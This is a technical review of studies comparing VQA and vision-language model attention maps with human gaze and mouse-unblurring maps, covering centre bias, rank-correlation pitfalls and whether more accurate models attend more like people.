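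A high correlation between datasets is also weak evidence that the maps reflect the question. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.709 between AiR-D maps for different questions about the same image. The correlation was 0.678 for the first second of viewing, 0.536 for the next and 0.439 for the last. People first take in the scene in much the same way whatever the question, and then look at what is relevant to it. Much of the agreement between any two human maps therefore comes from people looking at the centre and at what is prominent in the image. In the first second, the AiR-D maps had a correlation of 0.47 with a central blob, compared with 0.15 afterwards, partly because viewing began at the image's centre. AiR-D's three-second limit gives these early fixations more weight, which may explain why it has the strongest centre bias in the table.

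Sood and colleagues write that gaze has more centre bias than both mouse datasets, as they had expected. Their figures show this for VQA-HAT but not for SALICON, which scores 0.479 against 0.473 for gaze. The gap for VQA-HAT is also uncertain, because Das and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.458 with a central map on their whole validation set, almost the same as for gaze. The choice of central spot probably doesn't explain the difference between the two VQA-HAT results, because rank correlation ignores how quickly the spot fades. The 410 shared pairs may have evidence further from the centre, and a fair comparison would need the gaze maps for the same pairs.

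### Do mouse maps overestimate the relevant area?

Sood and colleagues conclude from example images that SALICON and VQA-HAT "seem to over-estimate relevant areas", and cite earlier studies that found the same. The correlations don't measure how much of the image a map covers, so they can't show whether this is true.

A rough calculation supports them on size. If each fixation covers a disc two degrees across, the ten fixations a person makes on a 30-by-30-degree AiR-D image cover at most 3.5% of it. VQA-HAT workers sharpened at least 28% of the grid on average, by the estimate from the human ceiling. The images and questions differ, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

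*Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful comparison of mouse and gaze on the same photographs. It used 700 images that 15 people had viewed with an eye tracker and at least 86 crowd workers had explored with a mouse. Neither group was given a question. The mouse maps overestimated attention to some areas and underestimated it in others, and they matched gaze worst in the background. Mouse users also agreed with each other less than eye-tracked viewers did. On a version of AUC that corrects for centre bias, one person's map predicted the others' with a score of 0.61 for the mouse and 0.76 for gaze. Even the pooled maps of 90 mouse users predicted gaze less well than those of 15 eye-tracked viewers.

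The mouse data did capture the general pattern. The shares of attention given to different kinds of content, such as faces, text and moving objects, correlated at 0.94 between the two datasets. Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that mouse data are acceptable for training saliency models but less reliable for evaluating and choosing between them. That is a reason for caution with VQA-HAT, which is used mainly for evaluation, although the viewers in their study had no question to answer.

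Kim and colleagues are more favourable. In ten experiments on charts, photographs, web pages and graphic designs, they found that clicks on a blurred image approximate fixations well, and they recommend the method especially for defined tasks. Strokes may be a larger problem than clicks. In *Voila-A*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared gaze with mouse traces that people made while describing images. The mouse users often circled an object, leaving a trail beside it, whereas people asking about an object tended to rest their gaze on it. The traces resembled gaze most when Yan and colleagues kept only about one in every 25 trace points.

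Calling the VQA-HAT maps an "overestimate", however, assumes that gaze shows the full extent of the evidence, whereas the workers were marking what another person would need to answer the question. Someone naming the animal in a photograph may fixate a cat's face once and see the rest of the body indirectly, while a worker may reasonably sharpen the whole cat. In that case, the larger map correctly shows what another person would need, and the gaze map underestimates what the viewer saw. Strokes that spill onto the background are errors under either reading, but the published maps don't distinguish them from deliberate marking of a larger area.

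Gaze is the better standard for claims that a model searches an image as people do, and unblurred maps are better for claims that it uses evidence people would accept. Gaze also partly reflects the eye's limits. A person has to look straight at a small sign to read it, while a model receives every part of an image at the same resolution.

### Gaze datasets since 2024

Most newer datasets differ from AiR-D and VQA-MHUG in whose gaze they record or in the kind of image. For GazeVLM-VQA, Wang and colleagues recorded gaze with a wearable eye tracker in places such as museums, supermarkets and parks. The dataset has 268 high-resolution photographs and 718 questions, which concern spatial relations (228), attributes such as material (171), written text (164), whether something is present (109) and the scene's general meaning (46). Yan and colleagues had already published a smaller real-world VQA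 dataset with gaze from a wearable tracker, although Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the first. The earlier dataset, VOILA-GAZE, has 100 questions from 16 people in two everyday settings.

In both datasets, as in the one by Madinei and colleagues, the gaze is that of the person asking the question. People ask about things they have already noticed, whereas participants in VQA-MHUG read a question and then had to find the evidence. Wang and colleagues also kept only about one second of gaze per question, from when the person was looking at the relevant evidence, which removes most of the search.

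For their main result, the researchers cropped each photograph to a box around the densest half of the gaze and gave the crop to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy rose from 80.78% on the full photograph to 83.70%, with 84% less image data to process. With the same amount of image data, gaze crops beat a shrunken copy of the whole photograph by 8.5 to 15.3 points across three models, while crops chosen by a saliency baseline did worse than the shrunken copy. Gaze evidently carries information about the question that a saliency baseline lacks. But the researchers had kept the part of the recording that fell on the evidence, so the result does not show that a full recording would work as well.

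*ChartGaze* and the dataset by Sarch and colleagues again involve people answering questions. In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they answered yes/no questions about 1,620 charts. The question stayed on the screen above the chart. The dataset has one map for each of its 4,638 questions, so nobody can calculate a human ceiling from it.

Sarch and colleagues collected 7,109 trials from 58 people: 2,652 on counting, 2,312 on charts and 2,145 on finding something in a crowded image. Participants explained their reasoning aloud, and they could zoom in around their gaze and place markers on things they had already counted or searched. The markers reduce the need to look back, so these maps should contain fewer repeat fixations than natural viewing. Talking may also change where people look and for how long.

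Gaze data are also available for related tasks. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes recordings of 49 people viewing 200 COCO photographs. Twenty-two of the viewers described the whole scene, and the other 27 chose a person in it and said what that person was paying attention to.

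## The first comparisons with models, in 2016

Das and colleagues ran the first test of whether VQA models attend to the same places as people, using the 1,374 validation questions in VQA-HAT. They compared the human maps with the attention weights of the two 2016 models described earlier. They reported one score for the Stacked Attention Network and three for the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, for maps guided by single words, by phrases of up to three words and by the whole question.

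Of the three maps, the question-level map affects accuracy the most. Lu and colleagues retrained the co-attention network with equal attention weights in place of learned ones, one level at a time. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.3% when they did this at the question level, but only to 56.7% at the phrase level and 56.8% at the word level. The question-level map is therefore the most useful one to compare with human attention maps.

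| Map compared with the human maps | Rank correlation, all questions | Rank correlation after the centre-bias control |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |
| Saliency baseline | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

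All four model maps match human maps better than random maps do, but less than half as well as human maps match each other. The saliency baseline, which does not use the question, scores almost twice as high as the best model map. Das and colleagues concluded that the models "do not seem to be looking at the same regions as humans". They also noted that the maps from the more accurate of the two models matched human maps slightly better.

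### Why the saliency baseline scored higher

Judd, Ehinger and colleagues built the saliency baseline in *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look* (2009), using the gaze of 15 people who viewed 1,003 photographs for three seconds each. The model scores each pixel by a weighted sum of features, including colour, contrast, detected faces and distance from the centre of the image.

Distance from the centre of an image strongly predicts where people look. In Judd and colleagues' data, 40% of fixations fell in the central 11% of the image and 70% in the central quarter. Their model with every feature except this one did only as well as distance from the centre alone. They mention two common explanations for the centre bias, that viewers sit facing the middle of the screen and that photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

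Human maps made by unblurring also have a centre bias, although a weaker one. Das and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from the questions. People wrote these while looking at the photographs, so they probably often asked about a prominent object in the middle.

To measure the bias, Das and colleagues made an artificial map with a single central spot. It had a mean rank correlation of 0.877 with the saliency baseline and 0.458 with the human maps. The central map was the same for every photograph and question, yet it too correlated better with the human maps than any of the four models' maps did. The saliency baseline, which analyzes the photograph, had a correlation with the human maps only 0.039 higher than the central map's.

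Rank correlation also favours broad maps over concentrated ones. Suppose a person sharpens 20 of the 196 cells heavily and 60 cells around them lightly, and leaves 116 untouched. If random noise breaks the ties in the human map, as in this test, a model that ranks exactly those 20 cells highest and the others in random order would score 0.27 on average. A model that ranks all 80 sharpened cells above the rest, but in random order within each group, would score 0.72.

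A central spot ranks every cell smoothly from the middle to the edge, so it does well whenever people sharpen a broad area near the middle. Attention weights are at a disadvantage because training hardly constrains the order of those close to zero, which barely affect the answer.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports a similar pattern in four captioning models, which differed only in the networks that processed the image and generated the text. Models with older LSTM text generators reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, but their maps were diffuse and changed less between two tasks than people's gaze did. Models with newer Transformer text generators had sharper maps that changed more with the task, but they reached only 47% to 74% of the ceiling. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a map depends on the task.

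### The control for centre bias

To remove the effect of centre bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that had a positive rank correlation with the central map, then scored the models and the baseline on the rest. The baseline's score fell from 0.497 to −0.063, while the question-level map still scored 0.114.

This makes the original result weaker evidence against the models. The baseline had scored higher because the evidence is often near the center of the image, and it lost that advantage where the evidence was elsewhere. The model maps still scored between 3.5 and 9.5 standard errors above zero, so they contain some information about the location of the evidence that a central guess lacks. That information probably comes from the question, since the map guided by the whole question scored highest.

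The control does not test this directly, because it never changes the question while keeping the image the same. A model that attended to any conspicuous object away from the centre could also score above zero. A direct test would check whether a model's map for one question matches the human map for that question better than it matches the human map for another question about the same image.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a test of this kind with two instructions instead of two questions. People had viewed 4,887 photographs either to search for a particular object or to remember the scene, and two current models listed the points they would examine for each purpose. On photographs that did not contain the object, the search maps from one model, Qwen3-VL, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the gaze of people who were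 searching and 0.19 with the gaze of people who were memorizing the scene. Its maps for remembering the scene correlated more strongly with the gaze of the people memorizing it (0.48) than with the gaze of those searching (0.35). The models' internal attention weights matched human gaze less closely but showed the same pattern. Current models can therefore adapt their maps to the task, but this doesn't establish that the 2016 models did.

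The control also has drawbacks. It leaves far fewer questions, and Das and colleagues do not report how many. If scores vary as much among these questions as in the full set, the larger standard errors imply that roughly 150 to 270 remained, or between a tenth and a fifth of the original number. The remaining questions are also unusual, because the evidence for most questions is at least somewhat central in the image.

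The selection works against the baseline as well. A map that resembles a central spot will tend to do badly on human maps chosen because they do not resemble one. Partial correlation, which estimates how well two maps agree once their shared relation to the centre is removed, avoids this selection. For the baseline, the reported averages give

(0.497 − 0.458 × 0.877) / √((1 − 0.458²)(1 − 0.877²)) = 0.22.

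This calculation is only approximate, because it uses averages over many images, but it suggests that the baseline captures something about human maps beyond their centre bias. By the same formula, the question-level map would score 0.30 if it were uncorrelated with the centre, and 0.15 if that correlation were 0.3. Das and colleagues do not report the models' correlations with the centre, so the models' lead over the baseline may depend on the choice of control. The models' scores also fell sharply on the reduced set, which suggests that their maps have some centre bias too, although the remaining questions may be harder.

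In both versions of the paper, Das and colleagues state that the trends among the model maps stayed the same in the control. They called this "promising" in June 2016, but in November 2016 they presented it as confirming that models and people attend to different regions. However, only the question-level map kept its rank, in first place. The word-level map moved from last to second, and the differences among the lower three are within the margin of error. The low scores on the reduced set fit the conclusion that models and people differ, but they come from a small and unusual part of the data.

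### Maps of influence on the answer

Attention weights might match human attention poorly simply because they poorly reflect what a model uses. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, instead measured how much each part of the image influenced the answer. Their model has no attention mechanism. It condenses the whole image into one vector and the question into another, combines them and picks one of 1,000 answers. Lu and colleagues list this design's accuracy as 58.2%, close to the stacked network's 58.9%.

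*Guided backpropagation* modifies the calculation of a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the probability of the model's answer. Ordinary backpropagation calculates this gradient by working backwards through the network, from the answer to the pixels. Many of the network's units pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation sends the gradient back through such a unit only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also replaces negative gradient values with zero at these units. This gives sharper pictures, but the result is no longer the true gradient.

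For *occlusion*, Goyal and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one cell at a time with a grey patch and ran the model again with the same question. Each cell's value is the resulting drop in the probability of the model's original answer.

Guided backpropagation maps and occlusion maps were converted to absolute values and compared with the same human maps in the same way. Guided backpropagation scored 0.292 and occlusion 0.173, both well below the human ceiling of 0.623 and the central map's 0.458. Low agreement was therefore not limited to attention weights, and a model without an attention mechanism could score at least as high as the models that had one.

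The choice of method also changed the score considerably. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a rank correlation of 0.136 with human maps for the same model design. The method uses gradients to find which features in the image network's last layer support an answer, and maps where those features are strong. Scores from the three methods differ by up to 0.156 on one model design, while scores for the four attention maps from two models differ by up to only 0.018, so a comparison of two models means little unless it uses the same method for both.

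Guided backpropagation has the highest score of the three, but much of that score may come from edges in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer. The guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, while Grad-CAM maps and plain gradients changed. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) explains this mathematically, concluding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, regardless of the network's decision. People often sharpen objects, which have edges, so such a map could agree with human maps without showing what the model used.

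Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images may explain the earlier result. If a picture contains a single object, maps for a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one set of categories. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for networks without this training.

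VQA photographs usually contain several objects, so they are closer to these pairs than to single-object pictures. It is therefore still unclear whether the score of 0.292 reflects the model. Scoring the same VQA model with random weights would help settle this, because a score near 0.292 would mean the agreement came from the image.

Occlusion measures influence more directly, but it gives a low value to any part of the image that the model can do without, such as a cat's ear when the rest of the cat is visible. The maps can still be informative about the model despite their low agreement with people. Goyal and colleagues found that the number of patches that changed the answer when covered predicted whether the model was right with 72% accuracy, without any human map.

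### Do models look at the same regions as people?

The numbers clearly support a narrow version of the claim by Das and colleagues. The attention weights of these two models match a person's ranking of the parts of an image much less closely than another person's ranking does. The difficulty of predicting human maps from the image and question does not explain this gap. In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017), a network trained directly on the VQA-HAT maps scored about 0.668 on the validation questions, which is 0.045 above the human ceiling and far above the attention weights.

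The models may often find the main evidence despite their low scores. In the example with 20 heavily sharpened cells, a model that found exactly those cells scored only 0.27, about the same as the real models. Yang and colleagues also examined by eye 100 wrong answers from the stacked network on another dataset, COCO-QA. They judged that the network had attended to the right region in 42 cases and the wrong region in 22. In the other 36, the question had more than one acceptable answer or the dataset's answer was wrong.

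Their standard was probably generous, since they were judging their own model and knew the correct answers. But the two results are compatible, because a bright patch on the right object is enough to satisfy someone looking at the map, while rank correlation depends on the order of all 196 cells.

The baseline's higher score does not show that the models ignored the question, because the central map also scored higher than the models, and it contains no information about the question or the photograph.

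Attention weights cannot establish the stronger claim that models base their answers on different evidence from people, because a high weight need not mean a large influence on the answer. The low occlusion score is more relevant, but redundant evidence may have reduced it. Individual cases do suggest that such differences occur. When asked what a person was hitting, one model examined in *Grad-CAM* answered "tennis ball", and its map suggested that it had inferred this from the context rather than from the ball.

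The 2016 results also cover only a few models. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports rank correlations with VQA-HAT of −0.201 and −0.195 for two much newer models. It used a different method to extract the maps, so the lower scores do not show that models' attention has become less like people's.

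## Whether more accurate models agree more with people

Das and colleagues compared their two models. The Stacked Attention Network answered 58.9% of questions correctly, and its map scored 0.249. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network answered 62.1% correctly, and its question-level map scored 0.264. They suggested that as VQA models become more accurate, their attention matches people's slightly better, and said that later models would allow a more thorough test. If so, closer agreement would be a sign of progress, and making a model's attention more like people's might improve its answers.

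Two models are very little evidence that more accurate models agree more with people. Even if accuracy and agreement were unrelated, the more accurate of two models would agree more with people about half the time. The difference of 0.015 in agreement is about 2.6 standard errors, so these two models probably do differ on questions of this kind. Testing them on more questions would make that more certain, but wouldn't show whether the pattern holds for other models.

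The result also depends on the choice of map. The co-attention network's word-level map scored 0.246, slightly below the less accurate model's 0.249. Its three maps average 0.255, but that lead is within the margin of error. Goyal and colleagues studied a third model, which has no attention mechanism. Its design is the least accurate of the three, but its agreement could rank first or last depending on the method used to extract its map.

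### ViLBERT and its object detector

*On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering* (Sikarwar and Kreiman, 2022) compared a much stronger model, ViLBERT, with the same VQA-HAT validation maps. ViLBERT is a Transformer, a network that repeatedly updates its description of each word or image region using a weighted average of the others. It processes words and regions in separate streams, and six co-attention layers pass information between the streams. The regions are boxes from an object detector.

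To make a model map, Sikarwar and Kreiman took the following steps for each co-attention layer.

1. The layer scores every word of the question against every box, and softmax turns each word's scores into weights across the boxes. Eight "heads" with different learned parameters do this in parallel.
2. Sikarwar and Kreiman averaged the weights over the eight heads and then over the words, which left one weight per box.
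3. They applied each box's weight to the pixels inside it and rescaled the result.
4. They scored the map against the human map in the same way as Das and colleagues.

ViLBERT scored 0.434. Sikarwar and Kreiman calculated a human ceiling of 0.618, almost the same as the earlier 0.623, so ViLBERT reached 70% of the ceiling, compared with 42% for the best map from 2016. ViLBERT's published accuracy was 70.92%, and they concluded that more accurate models correlate better with people. However, ViLBERT's 0.434 is slightly below the 0.458 that a central spot scores on these questions.

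Agreement rose with each layer up to the fourth and then levelled off. When ViLBERT received more boxes, agreement rose in layers 3 to 6, and accuracy on the VQA-HAT questions rose from 76.57% with 36 boxes to 79.39% with 72 and 80.83% with 108. This is better evidence of a link between accuracy and agreement than a comparison of unrelated models, because only the number of boxes changed.

But more boxes could raise accuracy and agreement for separate reasons. With only 36 boxes, the detector may miss the object in the question, and ViLBERT can't attend to an object that has no box. Extra boxes also cover more of the image and vary more in shape and size. The map then has fewer uncovered cells and more distinct values, which can raise a rank correlation even if the model is no better at attending to the relevant regions.

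Sikarwar and Kreiman argue that the remaining gap in agreement is related to a gap in accuracy between models and people. But on these questions, the accuracy gap may already have closed. ViLBERT scored 80.83%, about the same as the 80.0% that people scored on original photographs when Das and colleagues tested their task designs, yet its agreement with people was well below the ceiling. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of questions and ViLBERT may have seen some of these photographs in training.

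### What happens when the question is scrambled or replaced

Two further tests show that agreement and accuracy don't always change together within one model. In the first, Sikarwar and Kreiman shuffled the words of each question. When "What color is the floor?" became "Is color floor what the?", ViLBERT still answered "brown", and its agreement went from 0.548 to 0.556. Across all the questions, agreement barely changed, while accuracy fell from 76.57% to 60.2%. Evidently, ViLBERT needs word order to answer many questions correctly, but word order hardly affects where it attends. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to unfamiliar input, since the model had trained only on questions in their normal order.

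Removing words from the questions gave similar results. Agreement fell most when nouns were removed and somewhat when prepositions or pronouns were removed, while removing other kinds of word made little difference. Much of ViLBERT's agreement with people therefore seems to come from matching the nouns in a question to objects in the photograph. This would often find the right object without establishing what the question asks about it.

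In the second test, they paired each photograph with a random question from elsewhere in the dataset and scored the resulting map against the human map for the original question. Accuracy dropped to 10.8%. Agreement also fell considerably in layers 3 to 6, so the question does influence the map. In the example with the floor, asking "Is this singles or doubles?" instead cut the score to 0.02. But average agreement stayed well above zero in every layer, and was higher than the 2016 models achieved with the correct question.

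The object detector can explain much of this. It proposes boxes around likely objects before ViLBERT processes the question, and people tend to ask about prominent objects. Suppose ten of the 36 boxes overlap on a tennis player, one covers the grass and none covers the sky. If all boxes had equal weight and the weights of overlapping boxes added up, the player would get 10/36 = 0.28, the grass 0.03 and the sky 0. The map would highlight the player whatever the question was. Agreement was well above chance even in the first co-attention layer, where the question has had little influence.

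The 2016 models used equal cells, so they lacked this advantage. Part of ViLBERT's improvement over them therefore comes from switching from cells to boxes. The best 2016 map scored 0.264, and ViLBERT scored higher than that even with an unrelated question. If its 0.434 comes from a comparable layer and number of boxes, the correct question added less than 0.170. Nobody has reported the same test for the 2016 models, so it is unclear whether ViLBERT's attention depends on the question more than theirs did. Scoring a map with equal weights on all of ViLBERT's boxes would measure the detector's contribution more directly.

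### Five models on VQA-MHUG

Sood and colleagues compared five models' attention with the gaze maps in VQA-MHUG. All five models had come first or second in a VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. Two are versions of MCAN, one with grid features and the other with region features. Sood and colleagues trained each model twelve times from different random starting points, kept the nine most accurate runs and averaged their scores.

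Sood and colleagues extracted both an image map and a set of weights for the question's words. They averaged the image maps for the three models that compute several at once. For MCAN, they used the weights from the final step, which condenses all the regions or cells into one vector, because it is unclear how the weights in earlier layers relate to parts of the image. They adjusted the weight of each box for its size before drawing it.

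| Model | Features | Accuracy | Agreement on the image | Agreement on the question's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN | Grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN | Region | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | Region | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | Region | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | Region | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Among the four models with region features, agreement with people on the image rises with accuracy (Pearson correlation 0.90). Adding the grid model, which is the most accurate but agrees least, changes the correlation to −0.45. Jensen-Shannon divergence, with its sign reversed so that higher values mean more agreement, gives similar correlations of 0.80 for four models and −0.45 for five. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that the trend appears only among the models with region features.

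Four models are too few to show whether more accurate models agree more with people. If accuracy and agreement were unrelated, four models would still produce a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction about one time in ten. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.45 to almost 1. The models' accuracies also span only 2.2 points, and Pythia and BAN are almost identical on both measures. A study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

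The agreement scores also cover only part of the validation set used to measure accuracy, fewer than 4,000 questions that Sood and colleagues selected because they were hard for machines. They used MFB and MCAN to judge difficulty, so the selection may affect those two designs differently from Pythia and BAN.

The two versions of MCAN are the most closely matched pair, and they go against the trend. The grid version was 3 points more accurate but scored 0.093 lower on agreement. The two versions use different image features, which can affect accuracy directly, and maps made of boxes have a different shape from maps made of grid cells. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attending like people harms accuracy. The grid version's agreement also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.026 compared with 0.003.

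Ma (2024), in *Analysing Human vs. Neural Attention in VQA*, retrained MCAN and compared it with VQA-MHUG and AiR-D. For AiR-D, Ma trained the model on GQA, the source of AiR-D's questions. Ma also tried smoothing the region maps with a Gaussian, which changes how the maps are drawn but not the model or its answers.

| Human maps | Features | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
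| VQA-MHUG | Region | 67.16% | 0.684 | 0.683 |
| VQA-MHUG | Grid | 70.19% | 0.648 | not applied |
| AiR-D | Region | 58.59% | 0.639 | 0.694 |
| AiR-D | Grid | 55.70% | 0.682 | not applied |

Without smoothing, the less accurate version agrees more with people on both datasets. Smoothing, which is a choice about how to draw the map, makes the more accurate version agree more on AiR-D.

Ma's scores on VQA-MHUG are also much higher than the published ones. For MCAN with region features, agreement rose from 0.602 to 0.684, although accuracy was almost identical (67.24% and 67.16%). This increase of 0.082 is larger than the 0.072 gap between the highest and lowest scores of the four region models that Sood and colleagues tested. For MCAN with grid features, agreement rose by 0.139. Ma suggests that the number of training rounds and small differences in implementation may be responsible, but did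 not find the cause. Variation of this size could easily erase a trend across four models.

Agreement on the question's words does not rise with accuracy either. Pythia and MFB have the highest agreement scores, although MFB is the least accurate of the five models, and both versions of MCAN score slightly below zero. The correlation with accuracy is −0.50, which is again too uncertain to support a negative trend. Low scores may partly reflect the point in the model where the weights are taken. By MCAN's final step, each word's vector contains information from the other words, so a high weight on "the" need not mean that the model relies on that word. A question-by-question regression by Sood and colleagues suggests that agreement on the words is more important than these averages indicate.

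### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The comparison by Sarch and colleagues covers the widest range of accuracy. They trained several versions of one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which names points in the image as it writes out its reasoning. They compared these points with human gaze and did not measure the model's internal attention weights.

They scored agreement in bits per fixation. At 0 bits, the model's points predict where people looked no better than an even spread over the image. At 1 bit, they make the places people looked twice as probable, on average, as an even spread does. When Sarch and colleagues split the human data in half and compared the halves, the score was 1.97. The following versions had no training on gaze:

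| Version | Accuracy | Agreement (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| Trained on reasoning found by tree search | 58.4% | 0.53 |
| Trained on reasoning written by a larger model | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with named points | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| Larger model's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 68.8% | 0.99 |

The correlation is 0.83 across a 13-point range of accuracy. This is better evidence for a positive trend than the VQA-MHUG averages, because all the versions start from the same model and are compared by the same method. In one exception, reinforcement learning with named points gave higher accuracy but lower agreement than training on the larger model's reasoning. The five versions are also not independent, since the last one continues the training of the third.

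Between the third version and the last, the model came to cover more of the places people looked at, about as precisely as before. The share of human fixations close to a named point rose from 38.2% to 52.0%, while the share of named points close to a fixation hardly changed, from 78.2% to 79.8%. The increase in agreement therefore does not necessarily mean that the model became more selective. Training that encourages a longer search could improve both accuracy and agreement without one causing the other. Sarch and colleagues conclude that stronger agreement alone does not imply better performance, partly because some versions trained on gaze agreed more with people but answered worse.

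Salamatian and colleagues compared four vision-language models on yes/no questions about charts, using attention weights from the models' early layers. They tested the models as released and again after training on chart questions without gaze data. They measured agreement as Pearson's correlation between the human and model attention maps.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Agreement | Accuracy after training | Agreement |
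|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 46.64% | −0.078 | 62.58% | −0.048 |
| InternVL2-4B | 49.86% | −0.060 | 63.91% | −0.028 |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.93% | −0.054 | 65.36% | −0.017 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 52.39% | 0.100 | 72.49% | 0.092 |

The four models rank in the same order on accuracy as on agreement with people, both before and after training. The ranking before training means little, because guessing would get about half the questions right. After training, accuracy and agreement are almost perfectly correlated, but this is mostly because of ChartGemma. It had already trained on more than 120,000 charts, which could have affected both its answers and its attention.

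The changes within each model support the trend less, because accuracy on these questions rose a great deal while agreement with human gaze barely changed. ChartGemma gained 20 points of accuracy, but its agreement fell slightly. The other three gained 14 to 16 points, but their agreement rose by less than 0.04 and stayed below zero. After training, TinyLLaVA was 10 points more accurate than ChartGemma as released, but it agreed less with people.

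Results from related tasks other than VQA also suggest that a stronger model does not necessarily agree more with people. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, a captioning model with about 63 million parameters matched human gaze about as well as Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, which are more than 100 times as large. Among the four small models in that study, the type of text generator explained 43% of the variance in agreement and the type of image network explained 9%, but the text generators also differed in size. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Fel and colleagues in which image classifiers' maps became less like people's as accuracy increased.

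Comparing larger and smaller versions of many current models would be more informative. *UIGaze* (2026) has this kind of design, with nine models from five providers, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. But it compares their predictions with human gaze on user interfaces, where there is no question to get right or wrong.

### Why scores from different papers do not form one trend

Published results cannot be combined to make up for the shortage of models, because agreement scores from different papers are not on a common scale. The Stacked Attention Network scored 0.249 on VQA-HAT, which was 40% of the human ceiling. One of the small captioning models in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* scored 0.243, which was 89% of a ceiling of 0.272. The ceiling was low because that study compared each map with one participant's gaze at a time on a 256 × 256 grid, so even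 two people's maps correlated weakly.

MCAN's higher score (0.602, against 0.434 for ViLBERT) does not show that it attends more like a person, because Sood and colleagues compared MCAN with averaged gaze maps, which have far fewer ties than the unblurred maps Sikarwar and Kreiman used for ViLBERT. Researchers also extract the model maps in different ways, which makes scores harder to compare. Sikarwar and Kreiman averaged all eight heads in each layer. For the captioning models with Transformer text generators, the researchers chose the one head out of 32 that best matched human gaze, which favours a high score. The negative scores in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* come from a different method again, so they cannot be treated as part of the same trend as ViLBERT's score.

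Accuracy figures are also hard to combine because the studies use different tests. The 2016 models were tested on the first version of the VQA dataset. ViLBERT and the VQA-MHUG models were tested on the second, whose answers are better balanced and harder to guess. Sarch and colleagues average accuracy over six other tests, while Salamatian and colleagues use only yes/no questions.

Dividing each agreement score by its human ceiling would remove some of these differences, but not those caused by how the map is extracted. Sood et al. and Ma used the same design and human maps, and therefore the same ceiling of 0.769, yet MCAN with region features would still reach 78% of that ceiling in one study and 89% in the other.

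## Whether agreement on a question predicts a correct answer

Comparing models by their average agreement leaves open what happens within a single model. A model may answer correctly more often on questions where its map resembles the human map, whether or not it agrees with people more than other models do. The two patterns can even run in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Accuracy | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Average agreement |
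|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Each model agrees with people more on the questions it gets right, but the more accurate model agrees with them less on average. Close agreement with a human map is therefore some reason to trust an answer from Model A, but choosing between the models by average agreement would mean picking the worse one. Neither pattern shows what would happen if researchers made Model A's attention more like a person's. Finding out would require changing the model.

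### The regression on VQA-MHUG

Sood and colleagues looked for a link between agreement and correctness within each of their five models. They used ordinal logistic regression, which here estimates how a set of predictors changes the odds of a higher VQA answer score. They used only the order of the score levels because the steps between them may not be equally important.

Each question has three predictors: the rank correlation between human and model attention on the question's words (*T*), the same for the image (*I*), and an interaction between the two. In its usual form, the regression is

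log [P(score above level *j*) / P(score at or below level *j*)] = *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*I* + *b*₃*TI* − *c*ⱼ.

In this form, a positive *b* means that more agreement goes with better answers. The published values have the opposite sign. Sood and colleagues explain that a negative value means the model is less likely to answer correctly as agreement falls. Statistics packages differ on this convention, so interpreting the direction of the results depends on that explanation.

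| Model | Average agreement on the image | t-value, image | t-value, words | t-value, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN (grid) | 0.509 | −8.32 | −4.60 | −8.33 |
| MCAN (region) | 0.602 | 0.21 | −5.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia | 0.584 | −1.83 | −2.83 | −1.81 |
| BAN | 0.582 | −3.62 | −2.20 | 0.53 |
| MFB | 0.530 | −0.05 | −3.32 | −0.21 |

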